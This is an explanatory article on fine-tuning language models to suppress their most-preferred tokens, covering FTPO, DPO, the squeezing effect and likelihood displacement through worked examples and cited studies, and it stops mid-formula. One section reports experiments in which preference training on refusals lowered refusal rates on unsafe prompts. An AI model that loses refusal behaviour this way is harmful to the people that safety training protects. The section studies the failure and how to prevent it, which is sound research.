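# Training a language model out of its most-preferred tokens: how it causes damage, how margin losses limit it, and how to test for it

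## What it means to train a model out of its preferred words

At each step in writing text, a large language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and the software running it picks one. Some picks come up far too often, such as the same heroine's name in story after story, the same phrase to restart a stalled chain of reasoning, or a paragraph copied from a book in the training data. Suppression is fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) that lowers the probability of such words in contexts where the model currently ranks them first.

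The unwanted word is the model's first choice, so weak training against it barely changes the output, and developers have to train more strongly. The weights that produce the word also produce everything else the model writes, so strong training can cause collateral damage, meaning any loss of ability or change of behaviour outside the suppressed pattern. In bad cases, the output becomes gibberish.

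### From scores to words

The units of text are tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit, written $z$ here. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

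Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them. A token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is five units higher is about 148 times as probable.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by the temperature. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and "temperature 0" is another name for greedy decoding. With both methods, the chosen token is added to the text, and the network uses the extended text to score the next position. In ordinary generation, a model cannot retract a token after choosing it, as noted in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on chatbots' overuse of the "not X but Y" construction.

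*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. At one position, the token "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", has 0.0005. The ratio is 1,980 to 1, so "Tapestry" leads by about 7.6 logits. Training would have to close that entire gap to make the two tokens equally likely, and if it closed only part of the gap, greedy decoding would still choose "Tapestry".

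### Which words, and why

Overused phrases are the most visible target. Paech and colleagues generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with Google's open model gemma-3-12b and compared word frequencies with human text. The name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in the human baseline, and the word sequence "heart hammered ribs" (with small words removed) 1,192 times as often. A name that people rarely use has a tiny denominator, which inflates its ratio. The baseline for single words was also a general word-frequency library, so part of the excess for a word like "stammered" may only reflect that fiction uses it more than other prose does. The overuse is still real, and many models share it. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overrepresented words for 98.5% of the 67 models compared.

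*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured the naming habit without a list of bad names. It used the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name, which averaged 7.3% across 20 models with no countermeasures. Newer models have lost some tics and kept others. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a September 2026 count, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than human writers did before ChatGPT, but its rate of describing what things are not was 12 times the human rate. These figures are best taken as a rough guide because the count was published by a marketing firm, Graphite.

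Developers can be slow to notice such a habit forming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward signal inadvertently favoured metaphors involving creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only to responses with it.

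OpenAI removed the cause instead of suppressing the words. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early for these changes to help, so for that model the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Removing the cause looks like the better remedy for anyone who can find it and can afford to retrain. Someone who downloads a finished open model can do neither, so suppression becomes attractive.

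Repetitive loops are a more practical problem. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a company post of July 2026, describes reasoning models that repeat a phrase like "Wait, let me reconsider" until they run out of space. This happened in 10.2% of completions from an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model on hard mathematics and coding prompts. According to Liquid AI, a few generally frequent tokens dominate the distribution when the model is uncertain, and each repetition makes the next one more probable. In its account, the model can't leave the loop at low temperature because the decoder keeps taking the top token.

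These loops open with " the" in 11.39% of cases, " So" in 4.51%, "Alternatively" in 3.22% and "Wait" in 2.56%. The model still needs these words, and suppressing them too much degrades its reasoning, so Liquid AI had to even out its training set to keep a few of them from dominating it. The aim in such a case is to lower the word's ranking at particular positions and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

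The remaining motive is to stop language models from reproducing memorised passages of their training data word for word, as they sometimes do. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) lists copyright, plagiarism, privacy and a loss of creativity as concerns.

### The training pair and the DPO loss

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights on a comparatively small set of examples. Many projects do this with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. To suppress preferred words, Paech and colleagues used a rank of 256, and Liquid AI recommends 128 to 256. These ranks are high for LoRA, and both groups report that high ranks let the model learn more with less degradation.

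Alongside the model in training, most methods keep a frozen copy from before the intervention, the reference model. The usual measure of how far the two have drifted apart is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the distribution of the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the model being trained puts more probability where the reference model puts little.

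A training example for suppression can be very small. In one from Paech and colleagues, the prompt is a request for a story followed by the beginning of the model's answer, "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token, the one to push down, is "Elara". The chosen tokens, which should end up above it, are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The example contains only a preferred ranking at this one position, without the rest of the story or any judgement of whole answers. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), the suppression method that Paech and colleagues propose and Liquid AI adopted, trains on these final-token pairs.

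The standard loss for learning from pairs is older and more general. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO for whole responses that people had compared, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), to the same prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

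The term $h(y_w)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the preferred response is under the model in training than under the reference model. To get the loss for one training pair, we subtract the same quantity for the rejected response, multiply the difference by $\beta$, apply the logistic function $\sigma$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and take the negative logarithm. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training pairs. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was at the start of training.

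The factor $\beta$ comes from the objective that Rafailov and colleagues started with, which was to maximise a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. A larger $\beta$ penalises drift from the reference model more heavily. They used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The loss they derived has no separate KL term. It uses the reference model only for the probabilities of the two responses in the pair, so it doesn't refer directly to any other response the model might have written.

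With a final-token pair the formula shrinks. Both "responses" are single tokens at the same position, so they share a softmax denominator, and the denominator cancels. What remains depends on the gap $\Delta$, the logit of the chosen token minus that of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \Delta = z_{\text{chosen}} - z_{\text{rejected}}$$

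At the start of training, $\Delta$ equals $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero.

Chen and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train models out of reciting memorised text. They gave a model the first 64 tokens of passages from a web corpus, measured how closely its continuation matched the next 32, and kept the 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely. Another model paraphrased each passage, and the paraphrase served as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. On Llama3.1-8B, the share of book snippets for which the model's continuation overlapped the original by more than half fell from 15.6% to 1.6%. Training on the paraphrases alone, without training against the originals, only reduced it to 11.8%, which is a good reason to accept the risks of training against them.

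The training also reduced the model's ability to quote texts that were never the target, because quoting them depends on the same capacity for verbatim recall. When asked for the opening of a public-domain book or for a well-known poem, the original model passed the same kind of overlap test 26.5% of the time, and the trained model 1.5%. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this loss on another model, Tulu3-8B, by mixing in general preference data and training the model to obey a copying switch in its system prompt. With copying allowed, its quotation recall was 27.5%, against 28.0% before training. They infer that the memorised text is still in the weights. Because they trained this version to copy on request, the result is weak evidence about a version trained without the switch, but it is still a concern for anyone who hopes to remove private data this way.

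### Leaving the weights alone

The simplest alternative is to list forbidden words in the prompt, but Paech and colleagues consider this of limited use and warn that mentioning the words may even backfire. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that when a fixed list of names was banned, new favourites replaced them, and the share of names that real people bear fell by more than half. In their own method, the model writes a story with placeholders and then proposes several sets of names. A separate program chooses among them, penalising names that have already come up often. This method needs no access to weights or logits. It suits names better than most things because a name is a single decision that the program can fill in afterwards.

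Token banning changes the logits during decoding. The developer adds a large negative number, such as −100, to an unwanted token's logit, so the token almost never appears. Banning a word that spans several tokens can also remove other words. If the vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also removes "cat" and every other word that begins with that token. With thousands of banned patterns, this severely damages the prose.

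Paech and colleagues' backtracking sampler avoids this by waiting until the whole unwanted phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the token that began the phrase, multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1, and samples again. A filter called min-p excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, so the new choice stays sensible.

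In the tapestry example, with $s = 0.2$ and a min-p fraction of 0.1, the probability of "Tapestry" drops from 0.99 to 0.0099. "Mural", at 0.0005, is only about 5% as likely, so the filter excludes it and the model still writes "Tapestry". This is the right outcome for an essay about tapestries. At $s = 1$, the rule is effectively an absolute ban.

Paech and colleagues found that rewinding cut throughput by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. They call these worst-case values, because few applications need lists that long and because their implementation wasted computation by generating text in chunks. Still, rewinding adds computation every time the model writes a text, whereas a developer fine-tunes the model only once.

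The sampler also makes fine-tuning easier. Each rewind identifies the exact position where an unwanted phrase began, the token that began it, and the plausible alternatives that passed the filter. Together these form a complete final-token pair, so the pipeline in *Antislop* collects its training data from rewinds, without human labelling.

### Two meanings of "model collapse"

The phrase "model collapse" is best known from the debate about AI-generated training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a decline over generations of models, each learning from text that its predecessors produced. Rare kinds of content disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original human data. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers,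 and argues that several of the most alarming scenarios rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers discarding all earlier data at every generation.

A suppression run risks a different kind of collapse, which happens to one model within one round of fine-tuning. The loss causes it, regardless of where the data came from. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) documents this collapse for gradient ascent, a crude way of making a model forget a text by training it to predict that text badly. The model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and it began to produce gibberish, which the paper calls "catastrophic collapse".

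Rafailov and colleagues give an example of degenerate output from unlikelihood training, a related method that raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones with nothing to moderate either change. Asked to summarise a post about a girlfriend who had not replied to messages, the model wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over. Paech and colleagues got similar output, with single words repeated, when they disabled one of the safeguards in FTPO. They call this "model collapse" too, although no model in their experiment had been trained on successive generations of synthetic data.

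## Where the probability goes when one token is pushed down

The probabilities at a position add up to one, so whatever a rejected token loses goes to other tokens. Which tokens receive it depends mainly on how probable the rejected token was when training pushed it down. We can see why by looking at a single position and treating each logit as a number that training can change directly. This simplification leaves out the effect of shared weights on other prompts, but it still accounts for some of the damage.

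### The change in each logit

The plainest suppression loss is the log-probability of the rejected token $r$, which gradient descent then makes smaller. By the softmax formula,

$$\log p_r = z_r - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The rejected token's own logit appears in both terms, and every other logit appears only in the second. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_r}{\partial z_r} = 1 - p_r, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_r}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq r)$$

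A step of size $\eta$ moves each logit against its derivative:

$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j$$

The step lowers the logit of $r$ and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability. Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, offers an intuition for this. A token's probability falls if its own logit falls or if the softmax denominator grows. Because $e^z$ grows fastest where $z$ is large, raising the largest logit is the most efficient way to increase the denominator.

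A token whose logit rises can still lose probability. It gains only if its logit rises by more than the average over the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability. For a small step, this works out to a simple test. Token $j$ gains if

$$p_j + p_r > \sum_k p_k^2$$

where the sum runs over all tokens, including $r$. The right-hand side measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals one when a single token has all the probability and is close to zero when thousands of tokens share it evenly.

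If $r$ is the model's top choice, $p_r$ alone is at least as large as the right-hand side, so every other token passes the test. Pushing $r$ down slightly then raises the probability of every other token. If $r$ is improbable and some other token dominates, the right-hand side is large, so an ordinary token fails the test and loses probability.

### Four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The table shows two separate steps from this starting point, both with $\eta = 1$. One is applied to the most probable token and the other to the least probable.

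| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| After pushing down A | 0.887 | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| After pushing down D | 0.961 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

Pushing down A changes little. Its logit falls by $1 - 0.90 = 0.10$, and B, C and D each become 11% to 15% more probable.

Pushing down D has a much larger effect. D's logit falls by 0.98, while A's rises by 0.90, B's by 0.05 and C's by 0.03. A gains six percentage points of probability, though D had only two to lose. Most of the gain comes from B and C, which each lose more than half their probability even though the update didn't target them. A step of $\eta = 1$ is large, but the probabilities move in the same directions with smaller steps. At $\eta = 0.1$, B and C still each lose about 7% of their probability.

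B and C lose probability because the gradient step adds 0.90 to the logit of A as well as lowering the rejected token's logit. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, sets up its derivation of the effect by lowering only the rejected token's logit. On that assumption B and C would gain probability, because the smaller softmax denominator would multiply the probability of every remaining token by the same factor, which is greater than one.

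### The squeezing effect

Pushing down an already unlikely token moves probability to the most likely token and away from nearly all the others. Ren and Sutherland (2025) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

Their proofs concern multi-class logistic regression, a classifier that turns a fixed list of features into logits through one trainable layer. In that setting a gradient step changes the logits as above, except that the squared length of the feature vector multiplies $\eta$. They prove that, whatever the starting distribution, a single step makes the rejected token less probable, because its logit is the only one that falls, and makes the most probable of the other tokens more probable, because its logit rises the most. They also show that when all the tokens start out equally probable, the unpushed ones share the freed probability equally.

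Ren and Sutherland label the other parts of the effect as trends. Probable tokens tend to gain probability and improbable ones tend to lose it. As the distribution becomes more peaked, fewer tokens gain, until only the most probable one does. This trend applies only when the peak is on a token other than the rejected one. The bystanders also lose more when the rejected token is less probable. In the four-token example, both cases start from the same distribution, but the bystanders lose probability only when D is pushed down.

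Ren and Sutherland simulated a classifier with 50 classes. In one run the model favoured classes 5 to 11, and they pushed down class 11, the most probable. The probability went to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the rest stayed almost unchanged. They then started again from the same distribution and pushed down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001. Class 11 rose sharply, and every other class fell heavily, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes, and they suggest that it would matter in language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens. That extrapolation is shaky because, as they note, the larger simulation may also have had a larger effective step size.

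The evidence for real language models is experimental. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probability of many kinds of response. It eventually fell for the preferred responses, and it also fell for the rejected ones, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. It rose for the sequence made of the model's top token at each position, in one run from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the training data).

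Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the same pattern on Pythia-410M. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of preferred responses fell by 11.90, while that of the top-token sequence rose by 5.85. The gap between preferred and rejected responses widened by 14.45, so the model had improved by DPO's criterion.

These DPO experiments used rejected responses written by people or other models, and the model being trained often gives such text a low probability from the start. But in suppression, the rejected token starts as the model's most likely token. The DPO results are therefore a better guide to the late part of a suppression run, when the token has become unlikely, than to the beginning.

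Ren and Sutherland also tried making the rejected responses less improbable before DPO by first fine-tuning the model on both the rejected and the preferred responses. This made both more probable. During DPO, other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the top-token sequence gained less. On Qwen1.5-1.8B after four epochs, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary pipeline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

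Mouiche and Bahi got a less encouraging result from this remedy on Pythia-410M. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55, but that of preferred responses still fell by 12.20, slightly more than under plain DPO. So the starting probability of the rejected text does seem to affect how much probability other responses lose, but raising it in advance does not reliably prevent the loss.

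### How far a top token has to fall

For a token that starts at the top, the first push is mild, and the trouble lies in how many pushes it takes. In the example A leads B by

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.05} \approx 2.9 \text{ logits}$$

Training has to close the full gap of 2.9 logits to bring B level with A, and change the gap by 4.9 to put B ahead by a margin of 2. The first step changes it by 0.15, because A's logit falls by 0.10 and B's rises by 0.05. In *Antislop*'s tapestry example, the gap was 7.6 logits, so a lead of 2 would take a change of 9.6.

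Repeating the step on A, with the probabilities recalculated each time, gives the following.

| Steps taken | A | B | C | D | B's lead over A, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.020 | −2.9 |
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.022 | −2.7 |
| 5 | 0.779 | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.039 | −1.9 |
| 9 | 0.331 | 0.443 | 0.147 | 0.079 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 0.044 | 0.778 | 0.121 | 0.056 | 2.9 |
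| 14 | 0.0002 | 0.980 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 8.4 |

The push gets stronger as A's probability falls, because the factor $1 - p_r$ is 0.10 when A has 90% of the probability and approaches one as A's probability approaches zero. The first five steps change the gap by about one logit, and the last three change it by 5.6 logits.

For the first nine steps, all three alternatives gain probability. B overtakes A at the ninth step and is more than 2 logits ahead by the eleventh. At that point C is four times as probable as it was at the start, and D is almost three times as probable. If training stopped there, the suppression would have worked and the model would have more variety at this position than before.

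Three steps later, A has almost no probability, and C and D are both below their starting values. The distribution is now more concentrated than it was originally, but on B instead of A. The log-probability of A has no lower limit, so the loss keeps falling and never reaches a minimum where training would stop. For this reason, some losses weaken the push on unlikely tokens, and others stop pushing at a margin.

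The push stays steady because the update lowers the rejected token's log-probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), which both study reinforcement learning, derive the logit changes for an update that lowers the probability itself. The alternatives' logits still rise in proportion to their current probabilities, but the whole step is also multiplied by $p_r$, so it shrinks towards zero as the rejected token becomes rare.

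The size of the total change matters even if training stops in time. Moving the gap by nine or ten logits requires larger changes to the shared weights than moving it by three.

### Why the runner-up takes over

When the rejected token is the model's first choice, the leading alternative is its second choice, so pushing down the first always raises the probability of the second, at least in the setting of the proof. The second choice's lead over the other alternatives compounds, because each gain in probability makes its logit rise more at the next step. B began with 1.7 times the probability of C, and after 14 steps it had about 70 times as much.

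*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model), describes a gentler version. It assumes that the logits of the other tokens keep their distances from one another. They then share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had, and once the rejected token has gone, the runner-up ends at

$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

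where $p_s$ is its earlier probability and $p_t$ that of the rejected token. In the example B would end at 0.5, C at 0.3 and D at 0.2. The paper's point is that even this is enough for a synonym to take the place of the suppressed word. The assumption understates the problem, though, because each gradient step widens the distance between B and C by $\eta\,(p_B - p_C)$.

When training suppresses a stylistic habit, the result depends on the model's second choice. If the second choice after one stock name is another stock name, training against the first mostly promotes the second. Mozo Quesada and colleagues saw new favourites replace banned names even without training the weights, so a list of only the current favourites will probably need extending.

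Li, Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with whole answers in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025). They trained the small model Llama 3.2 1B to forget facts about invented authors, using NPO, a variant of DPO that uses only rejected examples. When asked which language a certain author writes in, the trained model still replied that she mainly writes in English, even though the probability score for the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to squeezing, with the probability moving to likely paraphrases. That fits the arithmetic, but there is also a simpler explanation. The training targeted one wording of the fact, so the model may have kept the fact and the ability to word it differently.

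Plain gradient ascent on the same benchmark produced the word "always" repeated endlessly. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports comparable damage on another unlearning benchmark. After gradient ascent, even with ordinary training on material to be kept, the fluency of Llama-2-7b-chat's answers to the targeted questions fell from 4.90 to 1.01 out of 5. The answers' perplexity, which is low when each token is easy to predict, fell from 8.60 to 1.33. A distribution concentrated on one token would produce text like this, but the low perplexity is only weak evidence for that explanation, because repetition is easy to predict whatever caused it.

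### Raising an alternative in the same step

All the steps so far only push a token down. Preference losses also push a chosen token $c$ up, and if both pushes are equally strong and act at the same position, their effects on the other tokens cancel. Pushing $r$ down adds $\eta\,p_j$ to every other logit, and pushing $c$ up subtracts $\eta\,p_j$ from every logit except its own. The sum is

$$\Delta z_r = -\eta, \qquad \Delta z_c = +\eta, \qquad \Delta z_j = 0 \text{ for all other tokens}$$

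DPO on a final-token pair makes exactly this kind of step, apart from a common factor that depends on the current gap.

Ren points out that this cancellation seems to contradict the DPO experiments, where squeezing occurs even though every rejected response is paired with a preferred one. In the thesis, Ren attributes this to whole responses sharing a context only until they diverge. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", then "think" and "don't" both follow "I", but later words follow different text, so the pushes on them no longer cancel. The paraphrase pairs that Chen and colleagues used against memorised text diverge in the same way.

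Ren tested this on a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and random training sequences. Training that only raised the probability of sequences made the predictions flatter. When training also lowered the probability of other random sequences with equally strong updates, the predictions became noticeably more peaked. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so the peaks must have come from the updates.

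When the chosen and rejected tokens share a context, the developer decides which token gains probability. Suppose D is again the rejected token and B is the chosen one. A single step with $\eta = 1$ gives probabilities of 0.839 for A, 0.127 for B, 0.028 for C and 0.007 for D. The probability goes mainly to B, whereas pushing down D alone moved it to A and cut B's probability by more than half.

Training on a pair of tokens, one chosen and one rejected, can lower the probability of other tokens even though their logits never move. With A rejected and B chosen, three steps put B 3.1 logits ahead of A and leave C at a probability of 0.027 and D at 0.018. When the steps pushed down A alone, a similar lead left C at 0.121 and D at 0.056. The pair widens the gap partly by raising B's logit, and the probability B gains comes from C and D as well as from A.

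## How the change reaches other words and other prompts

In a real network, training cannot change one logit on its own. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, called the hidden state $h$. It also stores a list of the same length for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's output embedding $W_i$. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, $z_i = \langle W_i, h \rangle$, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.

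Training can lower a rejected token's logit by changing the token's output embedding. Every prompt uses the same embedding, so the token's logit changes in other prompts too. Training can also lower the logit by changing the weights that produce the hidden state. The model computes every candidate token's logit at that position from the same hidden state, so the other logits change too. These weights also process every other prompt, so logits there can change as well. A LoRA adapter that leaves the output embeddings frozen can lower the logit only by changing the hidden state.

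### The influence of one training step

Ren and Sutherland give a formula for how a small gradient step on one prompt, $x$, changes the predictions for another prompt, $x'$. It has three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \; A(x')\; K(x', x)\; G(x)$$

The factor on the right, $G$, is the error signal. It lists how the loss at the trained prompt changes with each logit. For a final-token pair under DPO, $G$ is zero for every token except the chosen and rejected ones.

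The kernel $K$ converts this signal into logit changes at the other prompt. It has an entry for every pair of tokens, which is the inner product of the gradient of one token's logit at $x'$ and the gradient of the other token's logit at $x$, taken over all the model's weights. The entry is large if the two logits depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero if they depend on separate weights.

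The remaining factor, $A$, depends only on the model's current prediction at $x'$. It converts logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting their probability-weighted average from each one. The four-token arithmetic corresponds to a kernel that is the identity matrix at the trained prompt and zero at every other prompt.

The kernel measures similarity by shared weights, which may not match similarity in meaning. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned language models, training on one ChatGPT-written response strongly affected other ChatGPT-written responses, however much their meanings differed. They suggest that a model's favourite idioms act as a kind of fingerprint. If so, training against an overused phrase may affect much of the text written in the same style, whatever its subject.

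The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one prompt on the others stays fairly stable during training. Without that assumption, a kernel measured at the start of a long run would be a poor estimate of that influence at the end.

### When the chosen token loses probability too

In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run, the preferred responses lost probability even as their lead over the rejected ones grew. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Their analysis starts with a single prompt that has one chosen token $c$ and one rejected token $r$. It assumes that training can change the hidden state and the output embeddings directly.

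In this setting, the movement of the hidden state changes every token's logit by an amount proportional to

$$\langle W_j,\; W_c - W_r \rangle$$

Changes to the output embeddings also raise the chosen token's logit and lower the rejected token's, each in proportion to $\|h\|^2$, the squared length of the hidden state. Among the other tokens, those whose embeddings align with $W_c - W_r$, the chosen token's embedding minus the rejected token's, gain the most. This difference can point in a very different direction from $W_c$.

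An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how this can favour a token of opposite meaning. The first number stands for negativity and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1.0, 0.2), "Never" at (1.3, 1.0) and "Yes" at (−1.0, 0). Training to favour "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between them, (−0.3, −0.8). If the hidden state moves by exactly that amount, the logit of "Never" falls by 1.19 and that of "No" by 0.46, while that of "Yes" rises by 0.30. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 0.73, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Direct changes to the output embeddings would push "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

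Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_c, W_r\rangle \;+ \sum_{z \neq c,\,r} p_z\,\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r\rangle$$

The first term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output embeddings. The sum covers all the other tokens, and a token contributes more if it is already probable and if its embedding aligns with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' embeddings.

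They tested this on prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement. The model answers in one token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
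|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

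Some of this is harmless, because a model that writes "yes" instead of "Yes" still gives the preferred answer. But when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, probability often shifted to tokens that meant the opposite. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning and with another preference loss instead of DPO.

The squeezing effect cannot account for these falls on its own; the hidden state must also change. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state stays fixed and only the output embeddings change, the preferred token never loses probability, because the upward push on it counteracts the squeezing.

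### Similar responses and the refusal experiment

With whole responses, the hidden states after each successive token matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^{+}_k,\; \sum_k h^{-}_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^{+}_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^{+}_k$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^{-}_k$ is the corresponding state for the rejected response. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. In the exact result, each inner product has its own coefficient. These coefficients are mostly positive in practice, so the score sets them all to one.

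The simplification worked well when tested. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher the group's score, the more the log-probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

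A response's total log-probability doesn't show which tokens became less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of likelihood displacement to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, lowering the total.

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They had each model generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, then trained it to prefer refusals to other answers. The models already refused fairly often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The researchers trained the models only to refuse, so a trade-off against helpfulness can't explain the decline.

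Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the decline and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the decline, but raised refusal rates less. The filter still worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more, so it has to discard most of the data.

### Whether suppression carries the same risk

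In the one-token tests, the preferred token was the likely answer from the start. In suppression, the rejected token is. That difference changes the prediction for the early steps, as a more general condition from *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) helps to show. In a small DPO step, the preferred response loses probability if

$$\nabla \log \pi(c) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(r) \;>\; \|\nabla \log \pi(c)\|^2$$

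where the gradients are over all the model's weights.

Applying this to suppression is an inference that neither paper tests. A token with a probability near one has a gradient near zero, because its log-probability is already close to its maximum. If the rejected token starts at 0.99, the left side is close to zero and the right side is not, so the chosen token gains probability. If the chosen token starts at 0.99, its own gradient is tiny and the right side is the square of that tiny number, so even a modest positive value on the left makes the token's probability fall. The one-token tests therefore started from conditions that make displacement easy, while a suppression run starts from the opposite conditions.

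Razin and colleagues' exact formula agrees. With its terms rearranged, the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$p_r\,\|W_c - W_r\|^2 + (1 - p_c + p_r)\,\|h\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq c,\,r} p_z\,\langle W_c - W_z,\; W_c - W_r\rangle$$

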